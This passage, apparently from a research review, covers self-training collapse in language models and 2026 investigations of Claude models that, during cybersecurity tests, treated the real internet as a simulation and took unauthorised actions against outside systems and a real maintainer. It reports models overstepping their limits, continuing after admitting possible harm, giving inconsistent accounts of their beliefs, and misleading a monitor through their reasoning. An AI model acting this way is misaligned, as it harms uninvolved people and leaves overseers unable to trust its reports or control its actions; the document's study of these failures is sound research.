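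Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. therefore propose the time of collapse as a test for choosing a model to train, and say that it takes little compute and requires no correct answers. But they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give, so measuring it this way requires correct answers even though the training doesn't.

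### Why a few problems are safer than many

Stability also depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on a test's own 40 problems, known as test-time training, was stable too and improved accuracy on both that test and another.

"Stable" here describes the model's general ability; its answers to the training problems can still be wrong. In one run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right and agreement was approaching 100%, but the model still improved on other problems. In another experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a certainty reward. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

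*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on many problems gives worse results. Some weights affect mostly one problem, while others, such as a general bias towards one answer, affect all of them. With N problems, a weight specific to one problem gets 1/N of the training signal, while a shared weight gets a signal from every problem.

In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, A and B, and each vote uses three samples. If the model answers A with probability p, the average push towards A is

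F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If one problem has p = 0.60 and another has p = 0.40, their pushes on a shared weight are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If a chance imbalance in the samples then shifts both problems slightly towards A, to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, and the shared weight moves further towards A. Had the probabilities started at 0.95 and 0.05, a similar shift would have produced a net push back towards B. Training therefore amplifies a shared bias while the model is undecided on the problems, but counteracts it once the model is confident. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident on each, so the bias has more time to grow.

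In Ding's simulations, 80% of the initial majorities were right. When the model collapsed, it gave the same answer to every problem. Its reward reached 0.999, while its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The threshold for collapse was about 536 problems at one strength of the shared weight, but it ranged from 60 to 5,750 across the strengths tested. Because the range is so wide, the similarity between 536 and the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse is not evidence for the theory.

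An experiment on a small transformer is better evidence. The transformer's task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding removed the shared bias by swapping the two halves of the input and subtracting the output for the swapped input from the original output, which cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. The network never collapsed with the bias removed, but almost every run collapsed when Ding put a strong shared bias back.

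The theory predicted individual cases less well. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models. A model can fail in this way even while giving varied answers. When rewarded for a balanced mixture of answers, the network still gave both equally often, but in a pattern unrelated to the digits, and its accuracy fell to chance.

### Removing the wrong self-labels

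If errors in the majority vote cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this by checking majority answers against the correct ones during training and ignoring every problem the majority got wrong. Training became stable. Without this filter, the majority answers grew steadily less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply, which is consistent with errors reinforcing themselves.

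The filter requires the correct answer to every problem, so it helps diagnose the failure but can't be used to train without labels. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs correct answers for only 20% of the problems. Small classifiers use the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers to predict which majority answers are reliable and which errors would do the most damage. The method keeps the majority answers rated most reliable, obtains correct answers where the expected damage is greatest, and discards the remaining problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

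| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for a chosen 20%, reliable majority answers, the rest discarded | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Correct answers for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, apparently because too many wrong majority answers remained. Using correct answers for the chosen fifth and discarding the doubtful problems came within about four points of full supervision at every size. The model's internal signals were useful here, but the classifiers that interpreted them had been trained on correct answers.

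On logic puzzles, majority-vote training raised the 1.7B model's score only from 0.8% to 3.6%. Training on the correct answers to all the puzzles raised it to 20.9%, and the new method raised it to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues had set the new method to use no majority answers for this model and task, so its whole gain came from correct answers to a fifth of the puzzles.

### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

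Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 34 from 4, 6 and 7 may take several attempts, but anyone can verify that 4 × 7 + 6 = 34. Proof checkers and software tests work on the same principle, and they don't become less reliable as the model changes.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, with each model checking its own expressions step by step. This worked much better than rewarding certainty. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking mistakes. The checks then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

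The model succeeded even though it was still judging itself. The difference is that it had to calculate the value of each expression and compare it with the puzzle's target, and most wrong expressions would fail that comparison if the model did the arithmetic correctly. The method depended on the model's arithmetic and on the wording of the checking prompt. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two wordings.

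Self-review worked badly for computer programs. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained code-writing models on 5,000 of their own programs at a time. Some runs used no filter, some used fixed outside checks such as whether a program compiles, and some had the model review its own work. In the clearest failure, the model's acceptance scores rose while its programs became less correct. Review weights each program in the training data by its chance of acceptance, so once a reviewer accepts everything, the weights are all equal and the review has no effect.

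Fixed checks kept the programs executable and sometimes slowed the decline, but every model that Song and colleagues trained this way ended up worse than it started. An outside check preserves only the property it tests, so a program that passes a compile check can still compute the wrong thing.

### Training on generated text

A model can also train on its own text without any reward. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" for the decline that follows when each generation of models learns from the text of the one before. Rare things disappear first. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the phrases a model writes, a sample of 1,000 phrases has a 37% chance of not containing it. A successor that exactly copies the frequencies in a sample without the phrase will never use it.

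OPT-125m, a small language model, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, worsened by 20 to 28 points. It worsened only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept in each generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text usually joins the old instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and the models' errors increased when generated stories replaced the originals but not when the two were combined. For linear models, they proved that the error stays bounded when generated data are added to the old. The i-th generation adds an error proportional to 1/i², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. When generated data replace the old, each generation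 adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Image models got slowly worse even when the original images stayed in the training data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. Keeping the original data stops a model from drifting away from it, but doesn't correct anything false in it.

More recent work qualifies both sides' claims. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but that without those assumptions collapse can be arbitrarily fast. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced some of the fastest declines to a software setting. Their sampling program used the same random numbers for every prompt and in every generation, so the same phrases kept being chosen and training made them more likely each time. In one model, the share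 of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, but only to 95% when each generation used new random numbers.

Using separate random numbers for every prompt corrected this but did not make self-training safe. Five of eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Those three still had high diversity scores, so Liu and Han detected the incoherence only with other measures.

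### Agreement before and after training

Agreement among a model's samples helps identify the right answer when that answer appears more often than any single wrong one. This happened on enough problems that majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 33% with two samples to 51% with 1,024. The vote drew on what the model had learned from text that people wrote.

Once a model has been trained to agree with itself, any earlier check of its agreement against known answers is out of date. An answer that started with 90% agreement and one that started with 50% can both end near 100%. The original difference was a reason to trust the first answer more, and recording the original model's agreement before training preserves that information.

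Training can still correct some errors, as it did on the competition problems, but you can't tell from the rewards which changes were corrections. In the worked example, the most common answer rises from 50% to 88%. Every number in that calculation comes from the model's own probabilities, so they would all be the same if that answer were right. The same is true of a full training run with majority-vote or certainty rewards, where the rewards, the weights and the final confidence don't depend on which answers are true. This is the bootstrapping problem again, except that each round of self-checking also changes the model.

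## How deployed models judged whether their surroundings were real

Several models in 2026 misjudged their surroundings even though, unlike a model that trains only on its own answers, they had received a great deal of outside evidence about them. During cybersecurity tests, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected them to the internet, and they took unauthorised actions against real outside systems.

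Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four such incidents in its own tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar one from its testing. Each transcript contains up to 2,000 actions, and the model wrote out its reasoning before every action. Investigators could therefore compare what a model wrote about its surroundings with the evidence it had, its next actions and, roughly, what its activations contained. Because the surroundings were real, they also knew whether the model had judged them correctly.

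### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only the property that a researcher trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which don't require anyone to choose a property beforehand. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the second to reconstruct more accurately.

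The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

If the two averages are 0.3 and 1.0, the score is 0.7. A second model that did not use the description and always output the mean activation would score 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To start with readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning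 of the words.

Editing the descriptions gives the best evidence that they mean something. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This could be just because the edit made mouse-related words more likely.

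A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't name any number, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

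NLAs also make things up. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of the claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 24% of the claims about specific details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. This helps a reader decide which claims to take seriously, but the researchers could measure it only for claims about the passage, because nobody can look up whether a description of the model's thoughts is right. The first model is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

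Independent researchers then tested how much the descriptions depend on the initial summaries. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims about the passages were right, down from 21% before the reconstruction training, and only 0.7% of the second's were. A high reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that the descriptions are true. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word may be much of what the reconstructing model needs. These NLAs were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

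### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values. It said the models seemed to have acted as they did because they believed their targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

In September it withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. For the new assessment, its researchers read the reasoning more thoroughly, stopped transcripts partway to ask the model questions, edited transcripts to see whether the model would act differently, and examined the model's activations.

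The researchers began with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. They showed each tool output from its transcript, without context, to separate copies of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. The acting model had clearly said so in only three of its actions, about 1%, and in one of those cases it reversed that judgment at the next step. The researchers made a similar comparison for an unreleased research model, using the part of its transcript where it tested whether the internet was real.

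| Judgement of the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies: real | 79% | 66% |
| Acting model: real | 1% | 31% |
| Acting model: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Acting model: ambiguous | – | 24% |
| Acting model: no view | 27% | 7% |

This gap overstates the bias to some extent. The copies had to answer a question, while the acting model commented only when it chose to. The acting model also knew that its instructions described a simulation, which is a good reason to give a single output less weight. If it was initially 99.9% sure its surroundings were simulated, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, it should still be 99.8% sure after one output. But after ten independent outputs the odds would be about even, and after 20 it should be 99.9% sure its surroundings were real. So the instructions could justify dismissing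 any one output, but they wouldn't justify dismissing hundreds.

The research model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It had some grounds for this, because a well-known public data store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. Mythos 5 often treated signs of reality as signs of an elaborate simulation. A model can avoid concluding that its surroundings are real by supposing that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet. No output can then count against this hypothesis, because every output is equally likely whether the internet is real or simulated.

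Anthropic suggests that training may have made the separate copies of the model more likely to conclude that their surroundings were simulated, since many training environments are. But the copies had the same training, so training alone can't explain why they judged the evidence so differently.

### Asking the model partway through

The researchers also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. Evidence that its surroundings were real had grown over the same period, so the share would have risen if the model had been following the evidence.

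The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and they asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2%, without any new evidence, when asked why it was going ahead.

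Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. A less damning possibility is that the model had no settled estimate and worked out a new one each time it was asked.

The research model's answers were more forthcoming. When the researchers suggested that it had explained away signs that its surroundings were real, every answer at least partly agreed, and 28% also concluded that the surroundings were real after all.

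### Changing the evidence

If a belief controls what a model does, changing the belief should change the action. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added details suggesting a real system to an earlier output. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it noted that it seemed to be dealing with a real service or a very complete simulation and wrote "proceeding regardless".

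A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet had much more effect. When the researchers added one, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When they instead reminded the model to stay within the task's limits, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action because it was already following it.

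In another incident, the research model stopped of its own accord when it recognised the name of a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. An explicit conclusion that the situation was real evidently did control the model's actions, but it rarely reached that conclusion from the evidence.

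When asked, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly said that its target was a real company 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also wrongly said that it had authorisation. More evidence that the company was real only reduced how often the model acted against it from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A monitor that checked only whether the model knew what was real would have missed its mistake about authorisation.

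### What the activations suggested

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. For example, the model wrote about a "simulated internet" while the NLA described the network as real. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text.

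The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. In 103 of these (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was constructing a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the NLA may just have described that argument.

Anthropic regards these readings as inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Even that may overstate what the 44 cases show. Interpreting them would require knowing how often an NLA gives the same signal during a run that really is simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. An NLA might describe a web page as "real" because the activation records that a working page has loaded, even if the model has drawn no conclusion about whether it is in a simulation. The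 other 190 of the 234 actions showed no such signal.

### Sixteen corrections

The AISI incident in July 2026 also involved Mythos 5. This time the model acted against a real software maintainer who had no connection with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

When a transcript becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took one such summary from just before the harmful step and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They gave the model each version and either let it resume its task, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it a direct question.

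After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued in all 25 runs. With an added section telling it not to proceed, it continued in three of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain line stopped the original plan. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in output the model had just read, while AISI's statements were part of a long summary. That would fit with the reminder losing its effect within three turns.

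Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued, but it also showed more suspicion that it was being tested. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

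They also catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The table gives some of them.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that the maintainer is part of the exercise |
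| A responsible test would never involve an outsider | 17% | This makes the same assumption |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Separate sources agree about the dates | 1% | Consistency is evidence against a simulation |

Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and reviewers are less likely to notice that an argument is invalid when its conclusion is true.

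To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a comparable harmful step in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the three newest Claude models in 1% or fewer. But GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newest Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which mentioned one in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.

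### Detecting whether a model knows it is being tested

Knowing that one is being tested is different from thinking that one's surroundings are simulated. A learner driver, for example, takes a driving test among real cars. Mythos 5 correctly judged that it was taking a cybersecurity test but mistakenly thought the internet was part of the test. A detector of test awareness would therefore not have exposed this mistake, but it could help researchers interpret the simulated reruns.

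Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for test awareness in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the NLA's 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions sampled at Anthropic met it, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It therefore seems to track something relevant, but the percentages aren't estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test. On one evaluation, the NLA missed awareness that the model had expressed in writing.

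Linear probes give a similar but weaker signal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. In each of six open-weight models, this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to remark on being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and usually no better than for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no such remark, so there were few remarks to predict.

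Adding the direction to the activations made such remarks more common, by up to 1.5 points on a three-point scale in the most responsive model. This suggests the direction is related to the idea of evaluation. But the original separation may not have depended on that idea, since the benchmark questions and conversations also differed in topic, style and length.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a model silently recognised a given prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a case where they would know. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across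 four sets of prompts, a Jacobian lens reached 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. Each figure is the best of many variants, so someone who had to choose one beforehand would probably do worse. On one of the four sets, all three methods performed close to chance.

This result is discouraging for detecting silent awareness, though the test may have underestimated the methods. Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may have changed. The symbol also followed exam-like wording much more than suspicions about why somebody was asking. The study did not include NLAs.

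### Mistake, bias or idle belief

The simplest reading of the incidents is that the models made a mistake. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and Mythos 5 usually changed course when it had just read that its target was real. When the research model was given a way to end the task without penalty, it took it every time within four turns of losing its original target. If this reading is right, asking a model what it believes works well enough, but its sincere answer may be wrong, so the tester should check the surroundings independently. This reading is reasonable for Opus 4.7, which told the researchers that it had permission and acted accordingly. It explains Mythos 5 less well, because that model acknowledged possible harm less often as the evidence accumulated.

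On the second reading, the model believed what it wrote, partly because of its task. Both investigations support this reading for Mythos 5, and the comparison with separate copies and the one-sided arguments are good evidence for it. The model need not have known that it was deceiving anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may reward whatever reasoning lets a model finish its task. Anthropic's data don't clearly support that explanation, because mild forms of such reasoning did not become more common during its models' reinforcement learning. But biased reasoning did decrease when Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded stopping at legitimate obstacles.

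If the reasoning was biased, a fresh copy of the model that sees only the evidence may judge the surroundings better than the model partway through the task, though it may lack relevant context. The acting model's explanation can also mislead a second model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, actions and results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated, so the monitor was no longer an independent check.

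The third reading is that the model had the right belief but didn't act on it. The best evidence is AISI's 16 corrections, where Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked but always continued when left to work. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, a representation that doesn't affect what the model does would not count as a belief. In Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts, a model could similarly use a false claim in one task and reject it in another.

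But the question itself may have produced the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues that it had not combined while working. In that case Mythos 5 had no idle belief during the task, because it drew the conclusion only when somebody asked. Even when it admitted that real harm was possible and the researchers pressed it, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. Most of its admissions were hedges such as a 10% chance, however, so they don't show how it would have acted on a firm belief.

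If either version of the third reading is right, a model's truthful answer to a direct question may be little help in predicting what it will do. Researchers have to change what the model reads and watch how it acts, which they can usually do safely only in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had correctly described the surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. A model that recognises simulations well and one that calls everything a simulation could both behave this way, and researchers could tell them apart only by observing them in real surroundings.
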